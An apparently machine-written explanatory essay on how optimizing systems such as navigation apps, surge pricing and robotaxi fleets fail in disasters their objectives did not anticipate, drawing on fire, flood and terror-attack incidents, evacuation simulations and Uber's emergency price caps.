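# How optimizing systems behave, and should behave, in disasters their objectives did not anticipate

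## What an objective leaves out and how a disaster exposes it

Many everyday services depend on software that makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, usually with no person reviewing each one. Navigation apps pick routes, ride-hailing companies set fares by formula, delivery companies match orders to couriers, social networks rank posts, and robotaxi companies run fleets of driverless cars. These are optimizing systems, which search a set of possible actions for the one that scores best on some measure. Engineers choose the measure with ordinary days in mind, when it mostly serves people well enough. Wildfires, terrorist attacks, blackouts and evacuations are rare, but they can change a city within minutes and make a high-scoring action harmful.

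### The loop these systems share

In *Using ML and Optimization to Solve DoorDash's Dispatch Problem* (Weinstein, 2021), the American food delivery company DoorDash describes how its dispatch software, DeepRed, handles an order. The software first lists the couriers who are free nearby or about to finish another delivery, along with other orders the same courier could carry. Machine-learning models, which infer patterns from past records, then estimate when the food will be ready, how long each part of the trip will take and how likely each courier is to accept. An optimization program scores the possible offers, weighing couriers' time against delivery speed, and picks the best combination for the whole market. The courier then accepts or declines. DoorDash continuously retrains the models on fresh data.

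The other services also estimate conditions, choose the action that scores best, act, measure the result and repeat. Waze, a navigation app with about 180 million monthly users, calculates average speeds from the phones of drivers who have the app open and uses them to recommend routes to everyone else. Uber raises fares in small zones where riders outnumber available drivers. The higher fare draws drivers in and leads some riders to wait, and the price changes again as the balance shifts. In the feed code that X (2026) published in May, a model predicts the probability of fifteen things a user might do with a post, such as liking, replying to, lingering on or reporting it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results and, after some filtering and adjustment, shows the posts with the highest totals.

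### Objectives and proxies

A system's objective is the quantity that engineers build it to increase or reduce. *Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) describes the standard form of an optimization problem, which has variables x that the system can change, constraints that rule out some choices, and an objective function f(x) that assigns a number to each remaining choice. The task is to find the x with the best f(x). Anything absent from both the function and the constraints therefore has no influence on the answer, however much people care about it.

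DoorDash's more recent planning system uses such a function. *Supercharging DoorDash logistics through causal ML and joint optimization* (Feng, Liao and Xie, 2026) describes software that covers nearly half a million combinations of place and time. For each one, it sets extra courier pay and the rate at which couriers carry several orders at once. It chooses these to minimize average delivery time, weighted by the number of orders, while keeping total cost within a budget.

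Feng and colleagues call delivery time a proxy for long-term order volume, which is what the company ultimately wants. They chose it because their team can influence it and because it correlates with cancellations and late deliveries. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the designers' real aim, and it matches that aim only under some conditions. Delivery time is still easy to measure during a flood, but the formula has no term for the danger of the trip, so any protection for the courier has to come from outside the formula.

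Economists and computer scientists call this weakness Goodhart's law, which *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) quotes in its usual form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Of the several mechanisms the law covers, the closest to the disaster case is extremal Goodhart, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes as optimization so strong that it leaves the range where the proxy tracks the goal. A disaster can cause the same failure without strong optimization, because the world itself moves out of that range while the software keeps using the same proxy.

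### Distribution shift and abnormal conditions

Engineers call part of this problem distribution shift, meaning that the situations a system meets differ from those its designers built or trained it for. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues, 2025) studies it in software that controls traffic lights, where a big concert or a severe accident can produce traffic unlike anything in the training data. In the study's tests, a method meant to adapt quickly to new traffic patterns had errors of up to 22% under some conditions.

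Their distinction between covariate shift and concept shift matters a good deal here. In covariate shift, the mix of observations changes, but the correct response to any given observation stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. More training data can often fix this. In concept shift, the same observation now calls for a different response. Taschin and colleagues point out that identical queues at a junction can develop quite differently over the next few minutes once the wider traffic pattern has changed. More examples from ordinary days would not help with that.

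An abnormal condition is a state of the world in which the usual link between the objective and people's interests no longer holds. A concert shifts the distribution but is not an abnormal condition, because the people driving home still want a short trip and travel time remains a sensible thing to minimize. In a wildfire, a driver would gladly accept an extra half hour to stay away from the flames. An abnormal condition can also occur without unusual data. An evacuated district at noon may produce much the same traffic data as a quiet district before dawn, so a check for unusual inputs could pass it as normal.

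### Three ways the loop goes wrong

A misread signal is an input whose meaning has changed. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) cites press reports that apps diverted drivers during fires in California onto nearly empty roads that were dangerous. The way an app estimates speed helps to explain how this can happen. According to Wazeopedia's *Where do speed estimates come from?*, a page on the Waze community's wiki, the app combines three things:

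- a rolling average of speeds from recent drivers, usually over five minutes
- average speeds from past weeks at the same time and on the same type of day
- the speed limit, when there is no other data.

None of these inputs shows why a road is empty. If the police closed it ten minutes ago, no new drivers cross it, so the estimate has to rest on historical data or the speed limit, both of which describe an open road. Waze accepts reports of blocked roads from its users, but this helps only if someone sends one.

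The loop can also produce a bad result from accurate information if its objective has an omitted value, meaning something people care about that was left out because it rarely mattered before. When people are fleeing an attack, a fare formula based on rider demand and driver supply raises the price of getting away. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains the general mechanism with a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment may, in the paper's words, "implicitly express indifference" about the rest.

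The obvious remedy is to add the missing item to the objective. Nokhiz and colleagues do this formally, by adding a weighted penalty for harm to outsiders and subtracting a weighted credit for benefits to them. This works for harms that somebody has thought of and can measure. Amodei and colleagues doubt that designers could list every possible harm in advance. Such a list is especially hard to write for disasters, because the values at stake may barely appear in years of ordinary records.

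Correlated action means that many copies or users of one system do the same thing at the same time. In the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, many robotaxis at dark traffic lights asked staff for confirmation at once. The requests were individually reasonable, but together they created a backlog, as Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) models a similar problem with two roads, where some drivers follow an app's fastest route and the rest keep to their habits. Each road has limited capacity, so when too many drivers choose the same one, the excess cars queue at its entrance.

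Models from different companies can also make correlated errors. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) examines trading agents built on large language models in simulated financial markets. Two highly capable models from different companies made more strongly correlated errors than two weaker models from the same company, so buying from several suppliers would not reliably protect against shared failures. The paper cites the Flash Crash of 2010 as an earlier case, in which trading algorithms with similar rules briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion of market value.

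These failures can occur together. An app that treats a closed road as a fast one will recommend it to a great many drivers.

### Working as specified and still doing harm

These failures can happen without anything breaking, and the car industry's safety standards treat them separately from malfunctions. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) quotes the standard ISO 26262, which defines malfunctioning behavior as "failure or unintended behavior of an item with respect to its design intent". A dead sensor or a software crash would count. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that remain when there is no such fault. These hazards arise when a particular circumstance, which the standard calls a triggering condition, exposes an incomplete specification or a limit of the technology.

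Koopman and Widen argue that even this is too narrow, because both standards concentrate on crashes and dangerous vehicle motion. A robotaxi that stops in its lane because its software cannot resolve a situation avoids a crash but may block a fire engine. By the time they wrote, the San Francisco fire department had reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. None definitively led to injury, but delay and distraction at an emergency are risks in themselves. Koopman and Widen propose treating safety as a set of constraints that a system must satisfy, in addition to reducing the risk of collisions. One such constraint would require a car to leave the travel lanes whenever a fire engine with its siren on is near, regardless of the crash risk its software calculates.

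A misapplied objective is one that a system pursues correctly in conditions where that objective should not apply. Engineers can find a malfunction by comparing what the system did with what its specification required, and they repair it by making the two match again. With a misapplied objective, engineers find no mismatch when they make that comparison. Every component passes its checks, and the performance figures may even improve during the emergency. Somebody has to change the specification or override the system, as Uber says its staff do when they cap surge prices in an area during major emergencies that affect public safety.

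The line between a malfunction and a gap in the specification is not always sharp. An app might send a driver onto a closed road because the feed from the highway authority failed, which is a malfunction, or because nobody ever connected such a feed, in which case the software may be working as specified.

### Noticing, deferring and degrading

Amodei and colleagues say that a model in unfamiliar conditions should often perform well. When it performs badly, it should detect this and ideally act cautiously or ask for human input. Applying this standard to a system already in service raises three questions.

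Koopman and Widen consider it harder for the system, or the people running it, to notice that conditions are abnormal than to carry out a safe stop. For example, a model that has seen too few examples of emergency tape may classify it as harmless plastic. Outside information can help, including an official declaration (an evacuation order, state of emergency or similar notice from a public authority).

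Deferral means passing a decision to a person or another system. Robotaxi companies defer decisions through remote assistance, in which staff respond to requests for guidance from driverless vehicles. A disaster increases the number of requests just when staff may be hardest to reach, so a plan for deferral also has to cover the case where nobody responds.

When normal operation is no longer trustworthy, a service should degrade gracefully, which means losing function in steps while keeping what matters most. *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021) gives the example of a survey drone whose software can recognize that land is flooded but cannot identify what lies beneath the water. The drone could report the flood without classifying the land underneath. Operators can also prepare a fallback mode, which is a simpler, pre-set way of operating. As a small example, Waze uses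 speed limits when it has no other data. It degrades less gracefully when the data connection is lost, and warns that users cannot find or navigate a route at all without one.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Incident reports establish that something can happen, but not how often. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that a harm enters a public database only if someone detects it, attributes it to AI, records it and reports it. Dramatic harms to vocal, English-speaking victims are the most likely to be included. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reaches a similar judgment about the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news coverage. Field data, such as trip records or prices, can show the size of an effect but seldom its cause. Feng and colleagues warn that DoorDash's ordinary records would make extra courier pay appear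 to worsen deliveries, because the company offers it when couriers are already scarce. They avoided this problem by running randomized trials, which would hardly be possible in a hurricane. Theory shows what follows from a set of assumptions, so the two-road model is informative about a real evacuation only to the extent that it represents drivers and roads accurately. Experiments can isolate a cause, but usually in an artificial setting. For *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024), researchers randomly assigned simulated vehicles to follow or ignore the recommendations of real navigation services, and found that wider use concentrated the recommended routes on fewer roads. This is good evidence of cause within the simulation, which did not include panicked drivers or burning roads.

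## Incident reports on navigation apps in fires and floods

Many of the reports that navigation apps send drivers toward danger concern the Skirball fire, which started beside Interstate 405 in Los Angeles before dawn on December 6, 2017. According to the Los Angeles Fire Department's *Skirball Fire Update* (2017), the fire burned 422 acres and destroyed six structures. The only injuries were minor ones to three firefighters. But the authorities closed part of the freeway, and thousands of drivers had to find another way through the hills.

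### What drivers, the police and Waze reported

One of those drivers was a reporter on the way to the Getty Center, a museum near the freeway. USA Today's *Waze sent commuters toward California wildfires, drivers say* (2017) recounts that Waze suggested back streets in Bel Air and a turn onto Bellagio Road, which led into the fire area. A police officer was stopping cars at the junction, but the app showed neither the roadblock nor the fire. Other drivers complained on Twitter. One said Waze had offered to save eight minutes by routing through a wildfire. Another wanted to mark the 405 as closed, but the app would not accept this from someone outside the area.

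That night the Los Angeles Times reported that the police had asked drivers to avoid navigation apps, and outlets such as Mashable repeated it. But Anibal Lopez, a police spokesperson, said in Slate's *Can You Trust Waze During an Emergency Like the California Wildfires?* (2017), "We're not telling people not to use the navigation apps." He wanted people near the fires to use them with caution. The advice was preventive. Rosario Herrera, another police spokesperson, said in Jalopnik's *LA Police Ask Drivers To Avoid Using Navigation Apps* that the department knew of no specific case in which an app had led a driver to a fire.

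Slate reported that officials at roadblocks had turned back cars that apps had sent there. *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017), from the local public radio station KPCC, cited officials who said that apps had routed some drivers into burning neighborhoods under evacuation orders. Both accounts can be true if officers usually stopped these drivers before they reached the flames, as happened to the USA Today reporter. The reports are therefore good evidence that apps sent cars to the edge of the fire area, but much weaker evidence that anyone drove into the fire.

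On December 8, city councilman Paul Koretz introduced a motion about navigation apps routing drivers through evacuated streets. It asked the fire and transportation departments to report on their work with app developers. Koretz (2017) wrote that the apps had recommended those routes "because the data indicated there was no traffic". He told City News Service, in a story that MyNewsLA published, that the resulting congestion hindered residents trying to leave and fire engines trying to enter. He thought "a simple change in the program code" could prevent it. Almost a year later, a committee report in Los Angeles City Council's *Mobile Mapping Applications (Apps) / Impact to Neighborhood City Streets* (2018) recommended that the transportation department negotiate a data-sharing agreement with the companies.

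Waze replied that its map had been behind on Wednesday morning but had since caught up. Its spokeswoman, Chelsea Russo, told USA Today that burning neighborhoods would have appeared as off limits within an hour or two. On Thursday the company told several outlets that it had marked about 110 road segments as closed. Carrier Management, an insurance magazine, reported about 150, probably because the number was rising during the day. According to Jalopnik, the city's transportation department had identified only 13 of the 110. Most of the rest presumably came from Waze's staff and volunteer map editors.

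### How a closed road becomes the best route

Koretz's explanation matches the way Waze estimates speeds. The times in this example are invented, but the steps follow the reports:

1. On a normal day the freeway takes 20 minutes and the hill road 30, so the app recommends the freeway.
2. The freeway closes. Its traffic moves to the other main roads, where drivers' phones report low speeds, and the estimate for the best main road rises to 50 minutes.
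3. Residents leave the hills. The last cars out may report free-flowing traffic, and no newer speeds follow, so the app's estimate for the hill road stays at 30 minutes or falls.
4. Police close the hill road, but the map still shows it as open. The app compares 50 minutes with 30 and recommends the closed road.

The last step can take a long time. KPCC reported that closures passed through several checks, starting with officers in the field, before the transportation department sent them to Waze. Nobody had sent the apps the borders of the evacuation zone. Waze users could report a danger, but this did not always change the route. KPCC described the empty-road explanation as possible, because each company keeps its algorithm private. The inference is strong, but only the companies' route records could confirm it.

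Without the checks, an app would accept closures faster but would sometimes accept false ones, which also send heavy traffic onto roads that cannot carry it. In September 2026 Google Maps showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed when it was open. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) describes how the app sent drivers onto a single-track country road and residents of three villages could not get out. *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) reports days of major traffic problems.

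### Floods and later fires

A flood is harder to map than a single blocked road because it can close hundreds of roads at once. When Hurricane Florence hit the Carolinas in September 2018, the number of closed primary roads in North Carolina rose from 60 to 100 within a few hours, according to *Travelers asked to drive around North Carolina to avoid Florence impacts* (Blanford, 2018). The state's transportation department warned that apps could not keep up, tweeting, "It is not safe now to trust them with your life" (Associated Press, in Claims Journal, 2018). The same story describes Miguel Melo, who blamed his GPS after his car stalled in high water in Lumberton on a drive to Florida.

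Waze may have known of some closures that the authorities did not, though. It said on the Monday that it had marked more than 1,300 closed roads in North Carolina, while Overdrive's *Portions of I-95, I-40 closed in Carolinas for flooding* gives the state's count that day as nearly 1,100. The two may have counted differently, but NCDOT also acknowledged, in an advisory that the trucking magazine CCJ printed, that it did not yet know of every closure. Its more damaging complaint, which Fox News quotes, was that navigation companies were sending people onto roads "that are confirmed closed and flooded". In those cases someone knew the road was closed, but the information had not reached the driver.

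After Hurricane Helene in 2024, the main complaints were about trucks. NCDOT's *Routing for Trucks Over 30' Due to Helene* told truckers not to use Google Maps, Waze or Apple Maps in the affected area because trucks were getting stuck on the routes. WUOT (2024) reported that local governments near the Great Smoky Mountains turned back hundreds of trucks. Cherokee Scout's *Problems linger in Helene's aftermath* adds that Google Maps was showing drivers a route over a winding gravel road. Such a road can be correctly marked as open but still be a bad choice for a long vehicle.

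The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 produced worse traffic than the Skirball fire, but there is little sign that apps caused it. In Pacific Palisades, police told drivers to leave their cars and flee on foot, and bulldozers later cleared the road. The University of Maryland's *UMD Research Sheds Light on Palisades Fire Pileups* reconstructs the evacuation from vehicle location data and highway sensors. Traffic through Temescal Canyon had slowed to 9 mph two hours after the first reports of smoke, and by 3:15 p.m. it had stopped on part of Sunset Boulevard. The researchers blame the terrain and the small number of exits, and do not mention apps. KQED (2025) describes a case where human directions also failed, in which police sent a woman west and then, half a mile later, back east, on a trip that took eight hours.

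The 2026 reports, including the one on the Scottish closure, concern more ordinary failures. *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts* (Pujol, 2026) revisits a 2023 case in which Google Maps sent drivers leaving Las Vegas onto a dirt track in the Mojave Desert. Google apologized, but an Arizona sheriff issued a new warning about the app in summer 2026.

Press reports cannot show how many drivers the apps led safely away, because a driver who gets past a fire without trouble has little reason to call a reporter and may never learn that the app avoided anything. The Associated Press story on Florence mentions one exception, a woman who credited Waze with keeping her out of floodwater during Hurricane Matthew in 2016. To count the others, researchers would need the companies' route records from the hours of the emergency, the time each road actually closed, and an estimate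 of where people would have driven without an app. They could not substitute an ordinary-day figure, such as the average 6.5% saving in travel time that Arora and colleagues (2021) estimate for Google Maps users from a traffic simulation of Salt Lake City.

### What the companies have changed

Google already had a crisis feature, SOS Alerts, when the Skirball fire broke out. It added a map of wildfire boundaries to the feature in 2020, and in 2021 it announced a worldwide wildfire layer for Google Maps in *New ways maps and AI keep communities safe and informed*. PhoneArena reports that driving directions now also show fires near the route. The fire maps are coarse, with a resolution of about 4 to 6 kilometers in the United States, and they cover only large fires, according to Google's *SOS Alerts, wildfire estimated impacted areas*. The Skirball fire covered about 1.7 square kilometers,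 less than the finest detail such a map can show.

These features inform the driver, but Waze's Evacuation Zone feature also changes the route. According to a Google help page, the app warns drivers whose destination is in an evacuation zone and takes others around it, "even if this increases journey time". This is the kind of constraint on the search that Koopman and Widen recommend, and it overrides the usual objective. During an active crisis, Waze avoids zones supplied in advance. For zones added in real time, Google describes an option to change the destination and cautions that the boundaries can move quickly. The feature fills the gap that KPCC identified in 2017 if the authorities draw a zone and send it, but they sometimes issue evacuation orders late.

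It is unclear whether Apple has made a similar change. The company did not immediately answer questions for CBS News' *Navigation apps could pose risk in California wildfires* (2017), and it did not respond to the Associated Press during Hurricane Florence.

### When every driver gets the fastest route

Even with a complete map of closures, a navigation app could slow an evacuation by sending too many drivers down the same road. Suppose 1,000 cars have to leave a town and each can take road A or road B. Road A always takes 60 minutes. Road B takes 60 × n/1000 minutes when n cars use it. With 900 cars on B the trip takes 54 minutes, so an app that finds each driver's fastest route will move the other 100 over from A. All 1,000 cars end up on B, and everyone takes 60 minutes. If 500 cars took each road, the trip would still take 60 minutes on A but only 30 on B, for an average of 45.

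No other split does better, because total travel time, 60 × (1000 − n) + n × 60n/1000, is lowest when n is 500. Drivers do not reach this split on their own because each one ignores the delay to the others. A driver who leaves A to join 900 cars on B saves about 6 minutes but adds 0.06 minutes to each of the 900 other trips, or 54 minutes in total.

Traffic researchers call the first result a user equilibrium and the second a system optimum. To reach the system optimum, an app would have to send half its users down a road that takes twice as long as the other, and they would have good reason to ignore its directions. Arora and Kreidieh (2026), in *The power of collaboration*, write that system-wide routing is "not yet present" in the top navigation products.

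Arora and Kreidieh, engineers at Google, describe a six-month experiment in ten large US cities in which Google Maps alternated daily between its normal algorithm and a modified one. The modified version steered drivers away from roughly 100 congested road segments per city when another route took a similar time. It changed the recommendation for fewer than 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on those segments and by about 0.35% across all the affected roads. Because the whole city switched algorithms each day, this is strong evidence that the modified version caused the increases. But the experiment covered everyday congestion and drivers gave up almost nothing, while an evacuation might require some of them to give up much more.

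### Simulated evacuations with app-guided drivers

Researchers mostly study that case by simulation because such disasters are rare and real data are scarce, as *Simulation Pipeline for Traffic Evacuation in Urban Areas and Emergency Traffic Management* (Chen, Shafi and Chen, 2020) points out. One of the more detailed studies, *Developing Transportation Response Strategies for Wildfire Evacuations* (Zhao and Wong, 2021), simulates a fire in the hills of Berkeley, California, that spreads like the 1991 fire in nearby Oakland. An evacuation order goes out after 15 minutes, and 7,438 households leave in 12,621 vehicles. Vehicles with app guidance recalculate their fastest route every 10 seconds, using speeds from the previous 20 seconds. The rest choose the route that would be fastest on empty roads and keep to it.

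Zhao and Wong varied the share of guided vehicles and ran each case three times. They measured the largest number of vehicles inside the fire's edge at one time and how many hours passed before every vehicle was at least a mile outside the evacuation zone.

| Vehicles with app guidance | Most vehicles inside the fire's edge | Hours to clear the area |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 943 | 3.2 |
| 15% | 782 | 2.9 |
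| 50% | 381 | 2.1 |
| 100% | 86 | 1.2 |

Individual routing with good information can be far better than no information and still fall short of the best coordinated plan. In the two-road example, individual routing gives a poor result, but the app makes nothing worse, because drivers without it would also crowd onto road B, which is the fastest when empty. In Berkeley, many small roads lead out of the hills, and guided drivers can spread onto them once the main routes jam. When Zhao and Wong had the authorities release four zones at 30-minute intervals, with only 15% of vehicles guided, the number inside the fire's edge peaked at 49 and clearing the area took 3.2 hours.

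The benefit of guidance also depends on the data connection. With half the vehicles guided, losing the connection after 30 minutes raised the peak from 381 to 474. Losing the connection after six minutes, before jams had formed, raised the peak to 979, slightly higher than with no guidance.

The simulation omits the failure that drivers reported in Bel Air, since no fallen tree or late closure blocks a road and guided vehicles always have accurate speeds while they are connected. Zhao and Wong warn that rerouting may not be safe unless closures are detected quickly. Their surveys of people who fled California fires in 2017 and 2018 also suggest that the top rows of the table are the realistic ones. Between 78% and 87% had a navigation device or app available, but only 8% to 19% used GPS to get out. These surveys were small and opt-in, but Washington State University's *Researchers work to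 improve wildfire evacuation planning* describes a similar preference for familiar routes among more than 700 residents of three states. If most evacuees drive from memory, apps may be most likely to misdirect commuters passing through, like those around the 405.

*A Simulation-Based Framework for Leveraging Shared Autonomous Vehicles to Enhance Disaster Evacuations* (2025) reports a similar result for a rural region. Across seven scenarios, the evacuation finished sooner when more of the vehicles were shared driverless cars, which the study attributes to the cars' ability to reroute.

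*Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a central planner that, in each period, recommends routes to groups of travelers, who either follow them or take a default route. The planner receives only noisy reports of road conditions, and it learns how likely travelers are to comply from the routes they take. If a detour proves slower than the familiar road, later travelers become less willing to follow recommendations. The planner's objective adds a penalty for each traveler who has not reached safety by the deadline, which ordinary travel time does not capture.

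On a model of the Eastern Massachusetts highway network, this planner achieved lower average and worst-case costs than planners that considered only the current period, even when those planners were given in advance the probability that people would comply. However, Guo and colleagues assume that travelers reject only the route and always accept their assigned destination, which excludes someone driving toward a fire to collect a child or a parent.

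## Incident reports and field data on surge pricing in emergencies

A navigation app that recommends a closed road has misinterpreted its data, but surge pricing can make it more expensive to flee an attack even when the algorithm has measured demand correctly. People disagree about whether this is a failure, because higher fares may also bring more cars.

### How a surge multiplier works

*The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing* (Hall, Kendrick and Nosko) describes how surge pricing worked in 2015. When cars were scarce, the software applied a multiplier to the standard fare. At a multiplier of 2.5, a $20 trip cost $50. The app showed the multiplier, and the rider had to accept it before the request went to drivers.

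The multiplier is meant to ration scarce rides and to draw in more drivers. Suppose 100 people near a stadium want a $20 ride and 40 drivers are free. At the standard fare, 40 people ride and 60 go without. Now the fare doubles. If 45 people walk or wait, and 15 drivers come from other areas, the remaining 55 people all get a car. But if no drivers come, the fare has to keep rising until only 40 people still want a ride. The higher fare then changes who gets the 40 rides and what they pay, but doesn't add any rides.

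Riders can react to a price within seconds, while drivers need time to notice it and travel. In the first minutes of an emergency, surge pricing therefore probably rations the available rides more than it attracts additional drivers.

### Sydney, London and New York

In December 2014 a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney, and people rushed to leave the business district. CNNMoney reported that Uber's fares there rose to four times their earlier level. The company first defended the increase as a way to bring drivers into the area. After an outcry on social media, it offered free rides and refunds of up to 200 Australian dollars. The fact-checking site Snopes quotes Uber's later apology: "We didn't stop surge pricing immediately. This was the wrong decision."

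Uber acted faster on June 3, 2017, when three men drove a van into pedestrians on London Bridge and then attacked people nearby with knives. Snopes compared the company's account with public warnings from the emergency services.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Just after 10 p.m. | The attack begins |
| 10:28 p.m. | The Metropolitan Police post a first advisory on Twitter |
| 10:37 p.m. | Ambulance service planners tell people to avoid the area |
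| 10:50 p.m. | Uber suspends surge pricing around the attack |
| Around midnight | Uber suspends it across central London |
| 3:58 a.m. | The police publish a first statement on their website |

Uber told Snopes that it had shut down surge pricing during the London attack before the first police statement. The shutdown did come before the statement on the police website, but it came 22 minutes after the police had tweeted. John (2017), in *Uber Criticized for Surge Pricing During London Attack*, counts from the start of the attack and gives a delay of nearly an hour. One user complained that night of a fare 2.1 times the normal one.

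The 22 minutes more fairly measure how quickly Uber's staff responded to a public warning, while the longer figure is closer to what riders experienced. Software alone could not easily have eliminated the delay, because a jump in demand looks much the same after an attack as after a concert. Staff also had to judge how large the emergency was. For about an hour after the first shutdown, someone who walked from the bridge to another part of central London could still have been quoted a surge price.

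Elvidge (2017), Uber's general manager in London, announced in *London Bridge Attack* that rides from around the affected area would be free. Refunds reimburse riders who paid, but they do not help a person who saw the price, could not afford it and closed the app. Only Uber's logs could show how many people did that.

Uber fares nearly doubled in New York after a bomb exploded in the Chelsea neighborhood in September 2016. Uber said it removed the increase almost immediately after learning of the explosion. Roberts (2016), in *Uber Slammed for Surge Prices After New York City Bombing*, found that the company's announcement came well before the complaints he had seen. Some riders may have been mistaken or posted long after their trip.

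Uber set out a more centralized procedure in 2018. Its Global Security Center would watch for crises around the clock, cap fares and refund charges made before anyone recognized the emergency, according to Engadget's *Uber pledges to cap trip pricing during major emergencies* (2018). Riders could also report a disaster through the app. After a shooting on the New York subway in April 2022, Uber disabled surge pricing and capped prices citywide, a spokeswoman told Fortune (2022).

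Uber now has four regional centers, and it says that it "may immediately cap trip pricing in the area" when one of them determines that a major emergency may have occurred. In 2022, Fortune described the policy as an immediate cap, without the "may". The newer wording leaves room for judgment but gives riders a weaker assurance. Under either version, the formula keeps running until people decide to cap prices.

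### Field data from a concert and an outage

Hall, Kendrick and Nosko provide some of the best-known figures on what surge pricing achieves. Hall was Uber's head of economic research, and Kendrick was one of its data scientists. Uber gave Nosko, an assistant professor at the University of Chicago's business school, access to internal data but did not pay him.

The paper's first example is a sold-out Ariana Grande concert at Madison Square Garden in New York on March 21, 2015. When it ended, the number of people opening the Uber app nearby rose to as much as four times its earlier level, and the number of active drivers rose to as much as double. The surge multiplier peaked at 1.8 and was above 1 for only 35 minutes. Ride requests rose much less than app openings, so some people apparently saw the price and decided to wait or travel another way. Those who requested a ride waited an average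 of 2.6 minutes, and the share of requests that ended in a completed trip did not change.

The comparison comes from New Year's Eve, less than three months earlier, when a technical fault disabled the surge formula across New York City from 1:24 to 1:50 a.m. The multiplier fell from 2.7 to 1, and riders quickly took the available cars. Expected waits rose to 8 minutes, and the share of completed requests fell steeply.

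It is unclear how many requests went unfulfilled. Hall, Kendrick and Nosko put the share at 25% in their abstract, but write in the main text that most riders were left without a ride. These statements cannot both be right. The 25% may instead be the share of requests that drivers fulfilled.

Even so, the outage is good evidence that surge pricing rations rides effectively on a busy night, because the fault was unrelated to demand. The evidence that surge pricing brings out more drivers is much weaker. In a footnote, Hall and colleagues cite the outage as a case in which drivers did not respond to demand, but the fault also stopped Uber from collecting the data that would show this. The concert data do show more drivers, but some of them may have known when the show would end and come for the easy pickups, and Hall and colleagues say they cannot claim that surge pricing caused the increase.

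Theory supports the company's case under certain conditions. Olin Business School's *Research finds Uber's surge pricing benefits customers and drivers* (2017) describes a mathematical model by Kaitlin Daniels, Gérard Cachon and Ruben Lobel in which drivers decide when to work. In this model, riders can gain from surge pricing if ordinary taxis cannot meet peak demand. The example is again New Year's Eve, when drivers would rather be at a party but are not afraid to drive.

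### When the trip itself is dangerous

A driver deciding whether to pick up concertgoers weighs extra pay against heavy traffic. After an attack, the same driver must also consider the risk of injury and may reach a police cordon before reaching any riders. A 1.8 multiplier might attract far fewer drivers than it would after a concert, and perhaps no price would attract enough. Roberts thinks drivers are unlikely to head toward an active terror scene without a financial incentive. But an incentive that worked could also do harm. In London, the ambulance service was telling people to stay away from the bridge while higher fares gave drivers a reason to go there.

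The closest field data come from Uber's response to Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in October 2012. Casabian (2012) reports in *Hurricane Sandy / Pricing Update* that on the day after the storm, Uber paid drivers twice the fare on every trip while charging riders the standard fare for most of the day. By the company's account, this tripled the number of cars on the road, kept them out far longer, and cost more than $100,000 in one day. The next morning Uber went back to surge pricing for riders and waived its own fees, warning that without surge pricing fewer than half as many drivers would work.

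These rounded figures come from one company, which published them to explain an unpopular decision. There was no comparison group, and demand was so high that a driver could expect constant work even at normal pay. The storm had also passed, so the figures are better evidence of drivers' willingness to work in difficult conditions than of their willingness to enter danger.

The episode does show that a company can separate what riders pay from what drivers earn. The surge formula raises both, but Uber paid the difference for a day. The London attack offers weaker evidence that drivers will work without higher fares. Elvidge thanked drivers for getting tens of thousands of people home that night, but he did not say how many would have been working anyway or what Uber paid them.

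### The cap in the New York agreement

After Sandy, Uber's prices drew attention from New York officials as well as customers. State law prohibits "unconscionably excessive prices" for essential goods and services during an abnormal disruption of the market. According to the Washington Examiner's *Uber settles with New York AG, will comply with price gouging law* (2014), such a disruption can result from bad weather, a power failure, a strike, war or another cause that leads to a declared state of emergency. "Unconscionably excessive" is hard to put into software, and in July 2014 Uber and the state's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, agreed on a numerical standard instead.

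City A.M.'s *Uber surge pricing curbed by New York attorney general* describes the New York cap as the normal range of prices over the preceding 60 days, excluding the three highest prices charged on different days. Uber's *Partnership with American Red Cross to Support Cities and Citizens During Disasters* describes a national version that excludes the three highest-priced non-emergency days of the preceding two months. The limit is therefore the highest price on the fourth most expensive day.

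Suppose the highest multipliers on a city's five most expensive days in that period were 4.5, 4.0, 3.6, 3.1 and 2.9. The first three drop out, so the cap is 3.1:

emergency fare = standard fare × the smaller of the current multiplier and 3.1

If the formula produces a multiplier of 5 during a flood, a cap of 3.1 reduces the fare for a $20 trip from $100 to $62. If it produces 2, the trip costs $40 and the cap has no effect. In a quieter city where the four highest daily multipliers were 1.8, 1.6, 1.5 and 1.4, the cap would be 1.4, so the same trip could cost no more than $28. The cap keeps emergency fares within what local riders have recently faced on busy nights, though those fares may still be high.

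Fortune (2015) reported that before a snowstorm in January 2015, Uber capped fares at 2.8 times the normal price in New York and 2.9 times in Boston, while its competitor Lyft promised to charge no more than double. A year later, Uber said it would cap uberX, its cheaper service, at 3.5 times the normal price if New York triggered the agreement limiting surge pricing in emergencies.

Because the cap depends on past prices, Uber could earn more in a future emergency by raising prices during an ordinary rainy rush hour, as a reader commenting on Leff's *Uber Agrees to End Surge Pricing During NY Emergencies* pointed out. The incentive is probably small, because Uber would need at least four expensive days within two months to benefit.

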